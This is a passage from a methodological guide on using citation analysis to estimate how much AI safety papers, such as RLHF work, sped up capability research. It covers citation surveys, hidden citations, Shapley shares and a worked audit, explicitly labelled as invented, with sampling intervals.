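Christiano assessed the effects of this research in a January 2023 essay, "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). He stood by his reasons for doing it, which were that training on human judgements was the simplest plausible approach to alignment and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study its failures and build something better.

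He also thought it had done little to speed up AI. Imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes at the time. The method would matter more as models improved, but by then someone else would almost certainly have developed it. Holding it back might even have been harmful, because people would have underestimated their models for longer, then made faster, more abrupt progress once they realized what the models could do.

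Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier, relied on this kind of training, and brought the industry a great deal of attention and money. Christiano answered that its success owed more to its conversational format and to how easy it was for anyone to try. Hendrycks and Mazeika had criticized training on human preferences more generally the year before.

The published experiments don't settle this. InstructGPT beat a much larger GPT-3, but that result overstates the value of preferences because InstructGPT had also trained on examples of good answers. The summarisation paper offers a fairer comparison. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. This large gap counts against the view that imitation was nearly as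 good, at least for summaries. It has no bearing on Christiano's other argument, that somebody else would soon have done the same.

### Why the two chains need different checks

An analyst is more likely to overestimate the influence of the induction heads paper than to underestimate it. H3, Hyena and Mamba all acknowledge the paper prominently and for specific reasons, but almost everything in their equations comes from other work. The analyst has to check what each paper borrowed, look for earlier versions of the borrowed material, and notice that the same few people wrote all three papers.

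Citation analysis risks missing some of the influence of learning from human preferences. Some papers use the method but credit only InstructGPT for it, and the method is also used in products that have no reference list. The analyst has to search for uses of the method as well as citations, and include citations between papers with shared authors.

The evidence that later capability work depended on the safety research is much stronger for learning from human preferences than for induction heads, but what would have happened without that research is disputed in both cases. People on both sides of the dispute over ChatGPT accept that OpenAI used the method. They disagree about how well imitation alone would have worked and how soon another team would have had the same idea, and the citations in the chain don't show either.

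## Whether citation counts measure influence or habits of giving credit

Reading a citation chain closely takes days, so most claims about a safety paper's influence rest on its citation count. Researchers have studied what these counts measure by asking authors about their own references, looking for copied references, and searching for ideas whose source nobody cites any more.

### What authors say about their own references

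*How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey of 9,380 authors in 15 fields. Respondents answered questions about one or two references from a paper they had published in 2015, and the analysis covered 17,154 citations. The main question was how much a reference had influenced the paper's research choices, on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project).

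Authors said 54% of the references had minor influence at most, such as prompting a sentence in the discussion. Only 17.6% had a major influence, meaning they shaped a core part of the paper, such as its method, or motivated the whole project. The 54% is probably a little high for an ordinary reference list, because the researchers sampled cited papers evenly from the most obscure to the most famous. Real reference lists contain a larger share of famous papers, which were more influential.

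The chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% if it had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. These estimates come from a model that allows for some authors being more generous than others. Although the chance rises with citations, about four in five references with 10,000 citations had no major influence. This helps explain why Zhu and colleagues found citation counts almost useless for identifying the references that mattered to a particular paper.

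The survey partly supports both accounts of why authors cite. Gilbert's account suggests that authors cite famous papers mainly to impress readers. If so, citations to famous papers should reflect less influence than citations to obscure ones, but the survey found the opposite. It also found that most references hardly affected the research, which fits badly with Merton's account that authors cite to acknowledge intellectual debts.

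An experiment inside the survey tested whether knowing how often a paper is cited changes how researchers rate it. About 15% of the respondents saw each reference's citation count and rank in its field before they rated its quality. This information lowered ratings of overall quality, novelty, significance and generalisability by about three to five percentile points for papers in the less cited half, but made little difference for papers in the more cited half.

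A safety paper with few citations may therefore have little influence partly because researchers can see that few others have cited it. Authors also said they had discovered highly cited papers earlier in their projects and knew their contents better. If so, even ceremonial citations could eventually bring a paper more careful readers. But the experiment tested only how citation counts affect perceived quality, and the rest of this explanation relies on correlations.

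Some authors may have overstated the influence of respected papers, as Zhu and colleagues warned. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this bias was small, because showing authors the citation counts didn't measurably change how much influence they reported. But this is a weak test for the most famous papers, since most authors presumably already knew those papers were famous.

None of the 15 fields in the survey was computer science. Each extra point of self-rated expertise in a reference's topic was associated with 0.37 more points of influence, about three times the difference associated with having ten times as many citations. Capability researchers who cite safety work are often citing outside their speciality, so a safety paper's citations from them may reflect less influence, on average, than its citations from other safety researchers.

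#### The team's earlier findings

In 2018 the same team had presented preliminary findings that pointed to the opposite conclusion. According to the abstract of *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, authors knew famous papers less well than obscure ones, and a citation reflected the same amount of influence whether or not the paper was famous. The team concluded that this supported the social constructivist account. Times Higher Education's *Academics cite work ‘they don’t know particularly well’* (2018) reports that the data came from a pilot survey in six fields, in which authors said more than 60% of citations had minor influence or less.

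The full survey is better evidence than the 2018 results because it covered many more fields. It confirmed only that most citations have little influence, and the team later reversed its 2018 conclusion that famous papers attract empty citations.

A reader of the news report objected that influence on research choices isn't the only legitimate reason to cite a paper, and this objection also applies to the full survey. A citation can credit a paper for one useful fact, even if the research would have gone the same way without it. The 54% therefore includes many citations that the four-level rubric would class as informative rather than ceremonial.

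### How counts overstate influence

Authors sometimes copy references from other papers. *Theory of citing* (2011) uses misprints in citations to twelve well-known papers to estimate how often this happens. Suppose 100 papers misprint a reference, but with only 20 different misprints. Probably 20 authors made their own mistakes and the other 80 copied someone else's. If authors copy correct references as often as incorrect ones, about 80% of all citations to the work are copies. The estimate from the real data was 70–90%.

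*Read before you cite!*, an earlier report on the method, concedes that copying a reference doesn't prove that an author never read the cited paper. It argues that before the internet, copying a reference took almost as much effort as typing it from the original, so people who had the original had little reason to copy. That argument fails for current AI papers because researchers often paste ready-made references from a database even when they have read the work.

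Copied sentences are a better sign of habit. *Citation sentence reuse behavior of scientists* (2017) found about 26,000 computer science articles with at least one citation passage copied word for word from another paper. Some authors may have reused their own sentences, but a repeated sentence adds little new evidence of influence, whoever wrote it first. An analyst who has collected citation contexts can search for near-identical ones and count each group once.

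Authors who rely on someone else's summary can also pass on its mistakes. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) matched about 13 million citing sentences with the most similar claim in the cited paper and scored how closely the two agreed. Agreement was lower when authors also cited an intermediary paper that had cited the same source, especially if the intermediary had described it loosely. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) showed 2,648 authors a real citation of their own work, and they judged 16.6% of the citations inaccurate. A capability paper that misdescribes a safety paper's main finding probably didn't build on that finding.

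#### References for reviewers

Authors add some references to please reviewers. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, studied this at ICML 2020 and at a conference on economics and computation, controlling for paper quality and reviewer expertise. At ICML, citing a reviewer's work raised that reviewer's expected score by up to 0.42 points on a six-point scale. The benefit is small, since a full extra point from one reviewer improves a submission's position by 11% on average. Authors don't know who will review their paper, but they still have a reason to cite likely reviewers.

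Requests made during peer review are harder to refuse. In *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Barnett examined 441 cases at four journals in which reviewers cited their own work in a review of an article that hadn't mentioned it. When the revised article cited them, 92% of these reviewers approved it, compared with 76% when it didn't. Authors who added the citation may also have been more willing to make other changes, so the citation may explain only part of the gap. In a 2024 article that Barnett quotes, the authors said they were citing 13 references because the reviewers insisted, although the references were "completely irrelevant to the present work".

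ICLR publishes its reviews, so when a safety reference first appears in a later version of an ICLR paper, an analyst can check whether a reviewer asked for it.

Authors find many references late in a project, even without a reviewer's request. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same survey, reports that authors found about 42% of their references only during analysis, drafting or review. References found during drafting scored about one point lower for influence, on the five-point scale, than those the authors knew before the project began.

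#### The famous paper for a common idea

When several papers make the same point, authors tend to cite the famous one. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* describes a similar pattern, in which eminent scientists get a disproportionate share of the credit for discoveries that several scientists made independently. This habit probably inflates the citation counts of a few well-known safety papers on risk, while equally relevant ones go uncited. The habit can also give a paper credit for older ideas, as when later authors attributed the associative recall task to the induction heads paper.

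A quick check is to replace the reference with a less famous paper on the same subject. If the citing sentence would be just as true, the citation is evidence of the idea's popularity rather than the paper's influence.

### Citations that language models write

Many authors now use language models to draft text and suggest references, which could change what a citation count means. Liu and colleagues tested how models cite by removing the citing sentences, 63,944 passages in all, from 1,746 papers at language-processing conferences in 2025. Six models then wrote replacements from the neighbouring sentences, the section heading, some details of the paper and the number of works to cite.

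| | Human authors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Citing sentences that contrast with or dispute the cited work | 19% | 11–17% |
| Citing sentences that support it | 21% | 20–41% |
| Citations of the authors' own work or a direct collaborator's | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |
| References that match a real publication record | 87% | 40–82% |

When the human author had written a contrasting citation, the models kept the contrast only 35–51% of the time. Depending on the model, the works they cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose for the same kind of citation, although the gap was much smaller for contrasting citations. The works the models cited for contrast were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older.

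If authors accept such suggestions, famous safety papers will get more citations from capability researchers who took nothing from them. A citation from 2026 would then be weaker evidence of influence than one from 2020. The one improvement would be fewer citations given only because the researchers know each other.

But this was a test of models, not of what authors publish, and authors who use a model can give it their own references and reject its suggestions. The six models, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also well behind the best current ones, and newer models may invent far fewer references. The preference for agreeable citations may be harder to remove, since giving GPT-5.1 web search barely changed it. Models may also have written some of the supposedly human sentences, in which case the true differences are larger than the measured ones.

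An analyst can look for a real change by comparing how often capability papers from before and after 2023 ceremonially cited safety papers of the same age.

### How counts understate influence

Citation counts miss any use of a paper that leaves no reference to it, including uses lost to what Merton called obliteration by incorporation.

*Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) measured how often papers mention a topic without citing the work that founded it. The study searched for phrases that almost always refer to one topic, such as "quantum discord" in physics, and for the founding papers that are usually cited with them. A paper that uses the phrase without citing any of the founding papers contains a hidden citation. Across 343 physics topics, founding papers had an average of 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The ratio was 8.8 for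 the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation.

The 0.98 average shouldn't serve as a general correction because it covers only topics that had hidden citations, and a few extreme cases probably raise it. Meng and colleagues' fitted trend gives only about 1,000 hidden citations for a topic with 5,000 ordinary ones, and they call their figures for individual papers provisional. Hidden citations can also be just as ceremonial as ordinary ones.

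Meng and colleagues found that the more papers mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. Citation counts are therefore most misleading for methods that have become standard. The researchers found hidden citations in computer science too, including for deep reinforcement learning.

An analyst can run a small version of this test on a safety method with a distinctive name. Suppose a full-text search finds 30 capability papers that compute Ito and colleagues' score. Twelve cite the original paper, 11 cite only a software library that includes the score, and seven cite nothing. The original paper's citation count captures 40% of the uses, and adding citations of the library raises the share to 77%.

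Choosing the search phrase takes some care because a method often gets its name from other researchers after it is published. For 79% of the founding papers, the phrase that later identified them was not in the title or abstract. Similarly, the title of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences doesn't contain "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

#### Credit that goes to an intermediary

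Papers with a hidden citation often cite a substitute for the founding work. In most of the physics topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60% of these papers cited another paper that did cite the founding work. The substitutes included reviews and textbooks, and InstructGPT is a similar substitute for earlier work on learning from human preferences. Wakeling and colleagues list studies from ecology and other fields in which 4–9% of citations were "empty", meaning that the cited paper only repeated a finding from another source.

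Following citations through an intermediary recovers some of this credit but also brings in many irrelevant papers. If 200 papers cite a safety paper and each is cited by 100 others, up to 20,000 papers are two steps away. Most will have taken nothing from the safety paper, so the analyst still has to apply the removal test.

#### Work that companies don't publish

The biggest gap is probably unpublished work at AI companies. If a company uses a safety method to filter its training data and releases only the finished model, no citing paper exists. Even a report on the model can cite dozens of benchmarks while including little about how the company trained it. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, omits the architecture, the training method and how the company built the dataset.

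Uncited uses of safety research are unlikely to be typical, since companies have the most reason to keep quiet about the methods that help them most. If a company publishes little, the lack of citations to safety papers is almost no evidence that it didn't use them.

Citation counts tend to overstate how much a famous paper about risks, which capability researchers can mention but not build into a model, has influenced capability research. They tend to understate the influence of a method that has become a default setting. Comparing the two by citation count could be badly misleading, even if missing citations and inflated counts balanced out on average.

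### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

The best evidence on a safety paper's counterfactual influence is usually whether somebody else came up with the same thing independently.

The analyst searches for papers, theses and code from around the same time that offer an equivalent to the safety paper's result. They must check that each candidate would have served the capability researchers' purpose and that its authors hadn't already learned of the safety paper. The gap between the safety paper's date and the candidate's gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the safety paper made the result available. In the invented example, the fraud team's score gives an estimate of five months.

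This method tends to miss rivals because a team that sees its idea in someone else's paper may abandon the project or turn it into an extension, leaving no independent discovery to find. Finding a close rival is therefore good evidence that the safety paper made only a short-lived difference, but finding none is weaker evidence that it made a lasting one.

In a simple model, the expected wait for a result depends heavily on how many rival teams are working on it. If each team has a 5% chance of producing the result in any given month, the expected wait with one team is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 months. With four independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds in a month is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, and the expected wait falls to 5.4 months. In practice the 5% would be a guess, so it is best to try several values and report the range.

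#### Shapley shares for two papers

When a capability result depends on several papers, it is tempting to credit each one with everything that would be missing without it. But this can credit the papers with more than the whole result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide joint gains that avoids the problem. It considers every order in which the contributors could arrive and averages what each adds on arrival. For papers A and B,

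A's share = ½ × gain(A alone) + ½ × [gain(A and B) − gain(B alone)].

Suppose a team improves an image classifier using Ito and colleagues' filter and a training method from a capability paper. The filter alone adds 1 percentage point of accuracy, the training method alone adds 3, and the two together add 8.

| Order of arrival | Added by the filter | Added by the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then training method | 1 | 7 |
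| Training method, then filter | 5 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 3 | 5 |

The shares add up to the full 8 points. By contrast, removing the filter would lose 5 points and removing the training method would lose 7, for a total of 12.

However, a Shapley share doesn't measure counterfactual influence. Suppose the two contributions are Ito and colleagues' score and the fraud team's equivalent. Either one alone adds 4 points, and using both adds no more. Each gets a share of 2, even though removing just one would leave the total unchanged. Shapley shares divide credit reasonably, but an analyst who wants to know whether a safety paper sped up capability research should ask what would have happened without it.

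Calculating Shapley shares also requires measuring the gain from every combination of contributions. For two papers, an ablation with four versions of the system is enough, but ten papers would need 1,024.

### Evidence beyond citations

Other records can fill some of the gaps in citation data:

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Author interviews | What the authors believe they took from a safety paper and when they remember finding it | Whether they remember correctly, or what other teams would have done |
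| Acknowledgements | Whom the authors thank for advice, data or comments | How much difference the help made |
| Reused code | That a project contains particular code, and often since when | Whether the result relied on the code, or whether a team rewrote the idea from scratch |

In an interview, it's better to ask which works shaped the paper before naming the safety paper, since people may otherwise say yes out of politeness. It also helps to ask, as the survey did, when they discovered the reference. If nobody on a capability team knew of a safety paper until they were drafting, it can't have directly shaped their experiments. Interviewing several co-authors helps because they may know about different parts of the work. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that authors reported less influence from references a co-author had added, possibly because they didn't know how the co-author had used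 them.

Acknowledgements are most useful when safety and capability researchers work at the same company. They can reveal advice that never appeared in a paper, but thanks for "helpful discussions" may refer to anything from a decisive suggestion to a casual conversation.

Code can provide firmer evidence. A project's revision history may show whether a capability team added a safety method months before writing its paper or only after finishing the main results. Code can also reveal safety methods that the team used but didn't cite. The analyst has to check that the program runs the borrowed part, because popular libraries contain many functions that a given project never uses. Analysts usually can't see companies' private code.

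No single piece of this evidence can show what would have happened without the safety paper, but the pieces can support one another. Suppose capability researchers say they started from a safety paper, their code copied its implementation in the first month, and nobody published an equivalent for two years. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the safety paper sped up their work substantially.

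### Why counts are still worth keeping

Bornmann and Leibel argue against abandoning citation analysis, even though they accept that up to half of citations may be perfunctory. They would rather get authors to cite more accurately, which may help future analysts but would not correct existing citations.

A better argument for keeping counts is that they roughly follow the influence authors report. If the curve that Teplitskiy and colleagues fitted holds throughout a paper's life, a paper with 1,000 citations has had a major influence on about 140 of the papers that cite it, while a hundred papers with ten citations each have had a major influence on just under 80 in total. Both cases have the same raw count, but their influence differs by a factor of less than two. That error is small compared with the hundredfold difference in citations between a paper with 1,000 and one with ten.

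Teplitskiy and colleagues consider citation counts a reasonable proxy for the influence of most papers because, in many fields, each new citation reflects roughly as much influence as earlier ones until a paper has about 100 citations. Yet Duede, one of the team, wrote in a blog post that the belief that citations account for influence is false "in the majority of cases". Both can be true because most citations reflect little influence, but a paper with many more of them will usually have had more influence in total.

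Longer reference lists don't necessarily make citation counts less informative. In Bao and Teplitskiy's simulation, rhetorical citing tended to bring counts closer to quality, and this effect was stronger when authors were allowed more references. But quality isn't the same as influence, and the simulated authors chose papers partly for their quality.

Counts are also cheap, and anyone can check them. Other ways of judging research can be very expensive. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a British assessment of university research that cost almost £250 million.

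Citation counts are less informative about a paper's quality. *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality*, an overview of citation theory, argues that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations. It finds no evidence that they reflect other aspects of quality, such as soundness, originality and value to society. Many citations from capability research may suggest that a safety paper was useful to those researchers, but they don't show that the paper was right.

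Citation counts are a reasonable way to decide which safety papers to examine first. If one methods paper has ten times as many capability citations as another of the same age, it has probably had more influence. But a difference between 200 and 240 could easily come from other authors copying a popular introductory sentence.

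## A worked audit of one paper's citations

Few analysts have time to read every paper that cites a popular safety paper, but they can read a random sample and estimate the rest. The audit below examines citations of an invented 2021 safety paper by Okafor and colleagues, and its numbers are also invented. The paper's first half surveys the ways language models give confident but wrong answers. The second half introduces a check that prompts a model with several wordings of the same question and flags inconsistent answers. A capability paper could cite the survey as background or use the check to clean its training data.

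### Drawing the sample

The analyst finds 3,000 papers that cite Okafor and colleagues and judges 1,800 of them to be capability papers. Another 300 are dual-purpose, and the remaining 900 are neither.

The list has to be complete before anyone samples from it. When Cunningham and Smyth collected their data in 2024, Semantic Scholar's interface returned at most 1,000 citations per paper. With that limit, an analyst here would sample from only a third of the list. Some entries will also be wrong. Nguyen and Eger checked some of Semantic Scholar's reference lists by hand and found missing and wrongly assigned references, apparently more often in older publications. If 15 of the first 315 papers drawn do not cite Okafor and colleagues, the analyst can ignore those 15 but should also lower the estimate of 1,800 by about 5%.

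A computer then puts the 1,800 papers in random order, and two readers separately apply the four-level rubric to the first 300. After discussing their disagreements, they class 36 citations (12%) as load-bearing. If the same share holds for all 1,800 papers, 216 of them depend on the audited paper.

### How far off the 12% could be

Another random sample of 300 would probably have contained a slightly different number of load-bearing citations. The Wilson score interval gives a range for the true share:

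[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

Here *n* is the number of papers read, *x* is the number with load-bearing citations, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *x* = 36 and *n* = 300, the interval is (37.92 ± 11.20) ÷ 303.84, or 8.8% to 16.2%, which implies a total of roughly 160 to 290 papers.

O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval*, notes that this interval is more accurate in most cases than the textbook one, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share in the sample. The textbook interval here is 8.3% to 15.7%, which is close to the Wilson interval. The two differ much more in small audits. If a reader finds no load-bearing citations in 20 papers, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, but the Wilson interval is 0% to 16%.

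Both intervals are slightly too wide for this audit because they don't account for the readers having read a sixth of the papers. O'Neill corrects for this by replacing *n* with *n*(*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* − *n*), where *N* is the total number of papers. The 300 papers then count as about 360, and the interval narrows to 9.0–15.8%.

### Reading more of the likely papers

Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label can help decide which papers to read. Suppose 225 of the 1,800 capability papers have it. The analyst could read one in three of those and one in seven of the others, which still makes 300:

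| Group | Papers | Read | Load-bearing | Papers each one represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 225 | 75 | 37 | 3 | 111 |
| Not labelled | 1,575 | 225 | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| All | 1,800 | 300 | 52 | | 216 |

The last two columns weight the result back to the full list. An analyst who skipped this step would report 52 out of 300, or 17%, and a total of 312 instead of 216. The same mistake is easy to make with published data. For example, Pandey and colleagues deliberately included extra generative citations in their hand-labelled set and warn that it isn't a random sample.

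Lin, Bun and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling*, give the standard formula for the uncertainty. Each group contributes

(group's share of all papers)² × (share of the group left unread) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1),

where *p* and *n* now refer to that group's sample. The labelled papers contribute 0.000035 and the others 0.000182. The square root of the sum is 0.0147, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.9 percentage points. The interval is therefore 9.1% to 14.9%, or about 164 to 268 papers.

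Here are the margins for four ways of choosing 300 papers, all allowing for the share of papers read:

| Design | Labelled papers read | Others read | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 38, by chance | About 262 | ±3.4 |
| Same proportion from each group | 38 | 262 | ±3.0 |
| More of the labelled papers | 75 | 225 | ±2.9 |
| All of the labelled papers | 225 | 75 | ±4.9 |

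Most of the improvement comes from splitting the papers into groups, and reading extra labelled papers adds little. Reading every labelled paper makes the estimate worse, because the readers then see few of the other 1,575 papers, which contain nearly half of the load-bearing citations. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends the proportional design as a starting point for a similar problem, using automatic scores to decide which AI responses people should rate. It found that uneven sampling sometimes helped more, but could also increase the error.

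In theory, the best split gives each group a number of readings proportional to its size times its standard deviation, a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The labelled papers get a weight of 225 × 0.50 and the others 1,575 × 0.25, so about 67 of the 300 readings should be of labelled papers. But the analyst doesn't know *p* for either group before reading. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) warns that Neyman's rule may gain little over proportional sampling when the standard deviations are similar or poorly estimated.

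#### How good the label has to be

In the example, 49% of the labelled papers depend on the work, and the label catches 51% of all those that do. These figures are probably optimistic. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) compared Semantic Scholar's label with human judgements of 1,783 citation passages. People considered 58% of the labelled passages impactful, and the label caught 53% of all the impactful ones. But a third of the passages in that comparison were impactful, and the label would be right less often where only 12% are. With *Crystal*'s error rates, even the best split would reduce the margin only from 3.4 points to about 3.1.

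The label did much worse in a test on ten papers, mostly about COVID-19. *Evaluating Research Impact Based on Semantic Scholar Highly Influential Citations* (Dardas, Sallam and colleagues, 2023) checked 217 labelled citations by hand and agreed with only 33, or 15%. At that rate, the label would be hardly better than chance in the Okafor audit.

Crystal itself is a better way to form the groups. It has a language model rank all of a paper's references against each other three times in random order and takes a majority vote. With GPT-5.1, it was right 72% of the time and caught 64% of the impactful citations.

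#### Adding a model's labels

A language model could also label all 1,800 citations, with the 300 hand-coded ones used to correct it. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that a popular recent method for doing this is the same as one that survey statisticians have used since the 1970s:

estimate = model's share for all papers + (readers' share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose the model labels 15% of all the citations load-bearing. In the readers' sample, it labels 16% load-bearing and the readers label 12%. Subtracting that 4-point difference from 15% gives an estimate of 11% for all the citations.

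The margin depends on how often the model's labels differ from the readers'. If they differ on 6% of the papers, the margin is about a quarter smaller than without the model. At 12% there is no gain, because labeling every paper "no" would do equally well. Above 12%, the margin is larger than without the model. In the check by Ratul and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels differed from people's 18% of the time on a similar question, so using it might have made this estimate worse. A newer model may well do better, and one version of the formula gives less weight to poor labels.

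### Choices that move the answer

None of these intervals includes the effect of the analyst's own decisions. The table shows how the result from the simple random sample changes with a few of them, with intervals rounded to the nearest ten:

| Choice | Papers covered | Load-bearing share | Estimated total | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1,800 | 12.0% | 216 | 160–290 |
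| Count dual-purpose papers as capability papers | 2,100 | 13.1% | 276 | 200–350 |
| Drop self-citations | 1,620 | 9.6% | 156 | 110–220 |
| Settle every disagreement as "not load-bearing" | 1,800 | 8.0% | 144 | 100–210 |
| Settle every disagreement as "load-bearing" | 1,800 | 16.0% | 288 | 220–370 |

To get the second row, the readers had to code 60 of the 300 dual-purpose papers. They found 12 load-bearing citations, which implies 60 among all 300. Including these papers hardly changes the share of load-bearing citations but raises the total by more than a quarter, so reporting only the share would hide most of the effect.

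Of the 300 capability papers in the sample, 30 share an author with the safety paper, and 10 of those depend on it. These self-citations make up a tenth of the sample but more than a quarter of the load-bearing citations. Measuring uptake by other researchers requires excluding self-citations, which lowers the share of papers that depend on the safety paper from 36 of 300 to 26 of 270.

The readers' disagreements affect the total most. Before discussion, both readers called 24 citations load-bearing, and they disagreed on another 24. They then accepted half of the disputed citations as load-bearing, which brought the count to 36. Their kappa was 0.62, which is respectable for this kind of judgement. But the total would be 144 if they had rejected all the disputed citations and 288 if they had accepted them all, and the intervals for those two totals don't overlap.

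Reading another 300 papers would narrow each interval but not this gap. It would be more useful to check the 24 disputed papers for an ablation, or ask their authors. People can also change their own minds. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), experts picked the four most important references in a paper, but when later shown a language model's suggestions, they often considered those reasonable additions. Having each reader recode some papers a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier labels, would show how stable their judgements are.

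### A second paper with fewer citations

Brandt and colleagues, who are also invented, published a safety paper in the same year. It gives a method for finding training examples that teach a model harmful behaviour, and its code works equally well for finding examples that make a model less accurate. Of the 900 papers that cite it, 600 are capability papers. The same two readers classify a random sample of 150 of those capability papers and find 75 load-bearing citations.

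| Measure | Okafor and colleagues | Brandt and colleagues | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citing papers | 3,000 | 900 | Okafor |
| Capability papers | 1,800 | 600 | Okafor |
| Load-bearing share | 12% | 50% | Brandt |
| Estimated load-bearing total | 216 | 300 | Brandt |
| Estimated load-bearing total without self-citations | 156 | 144 | Too close to call |

The survey by Okafor and colleagues has more citations mainly because it is convenient to cite in an introduction. Zhu and colleagues suspected something similar of review articles, which tend to be highly cited but may be less likely to seem influential to the researchers who cite them.

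The Brandt paper leads in load-bearing citations by 84, with a margin of error of about 82, so the result only just excludes a tie. It still leads despite the readers' disagreements, as long as the analyst treats disputed citations the same way for both papers. Suppose both readers called 63 of the Brandt paper's citations load-bearing, and only one reader did so for another 24. The Brandt paper's estimated lead is then 252 to 144 if the analyst excludes every disputed citation, and 348 to 288 if the analyst counts them all. A comparison can be more reliable than either total because a strict reader lowers both.

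But the lead disappears when self-citations are excluded, because Brandt and colleagues kept building on their own method. This may be common among less cited papers. Frachtenberg found that self-citations were more common among computer systems papers with fewer citations after five years, and *Exploring the dynamics of external and self-citations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for individual computer scientists.

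Using a language model's labels for both papers could also bias the comparison between them. Suppose the model overstates the load-bearing share by 4 points for Okafor and colleagues and by 10 points for Brandt and colleagues. Applying one average correction to both would leave the difference between them wrong by 6 points. Mozer shows that collecting more hand labels doesn't reduce this kind of bias, so each paper needs its own correction.

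Neither order ranks the papers by harm. The counts weight all load-bearing citations equally, although one of Okafor and colleagues' 216 might come from work that made a leading model much cheaper to train, while most of Brandt and colleagues' 300 come from work that improved the sorting of plant photographs. Much of the same progress might also have happened without Brandt and colleagues' method. The counts also leave out unpublished use and any good the papers did for safety.

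### Checking someone else's analysis

The *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* is a general guideline for reporting citation studies and similar work. These questions are for analyses of how capability papers cite safety papers:

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Did the analyst define safety and capability papers before looking at citation counts? | Picking the definition that gives the preferred answer |
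| Is the list of citing papers complete, with duplicates merged? | Sampling only what an index happened to return, or counting a paper twice |
| Did anyone check which citing papers are really capability papers? | Presenting safety researchers' citations of each other as capability uptake |
| Did a computer choose the sample at random? | Reading the papers that already looked important |
| If the sample favoured some papers, did the analyst weight the result back? | Overstating the load-bearing share, as in 17% instead of 12% |
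| Did two people code separately and report their agreement before any discussion? | Treating one person's judgement as a measurement |
| Does each load-bearing label come with a quotation and a named element? | Mistaking praise or a long discussion for dependence |
| Does the estimate have an interval, and does it allow for classifier error if a model did the labelling? | Reading a small difference as a real one |
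| Are there results with and without dual-purpose papers and self-citations? | A finding that rests on a single choice |
| In a comparison, are the papers about the same age, and did the same people code both? | Mistaking extra time or a stricter reader for a difference in influence |
| Does the conclusion stop at dependence? | Presenting a count of citations as a measure of harm or of time saved |

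A reader can often calculate a missing weight or interval from the published numbers. If the analyst didn't record quotations, someone has to read the papers again.

A good summary of the invented audit would be: "We estimate that 12% of the 1,800 capability papers citing Okafor and colleagues depend on that paper for their main method or result (95% interval 9–16%, or about 160–290 papers). This is based on two readers' coding of 300 papers chosen at random. The estimate would be 8% if we counted every paper the readers disagreed on as not dependent, and 16% if we counted them all as dependent. It doesn't show what would have happened without the paper."
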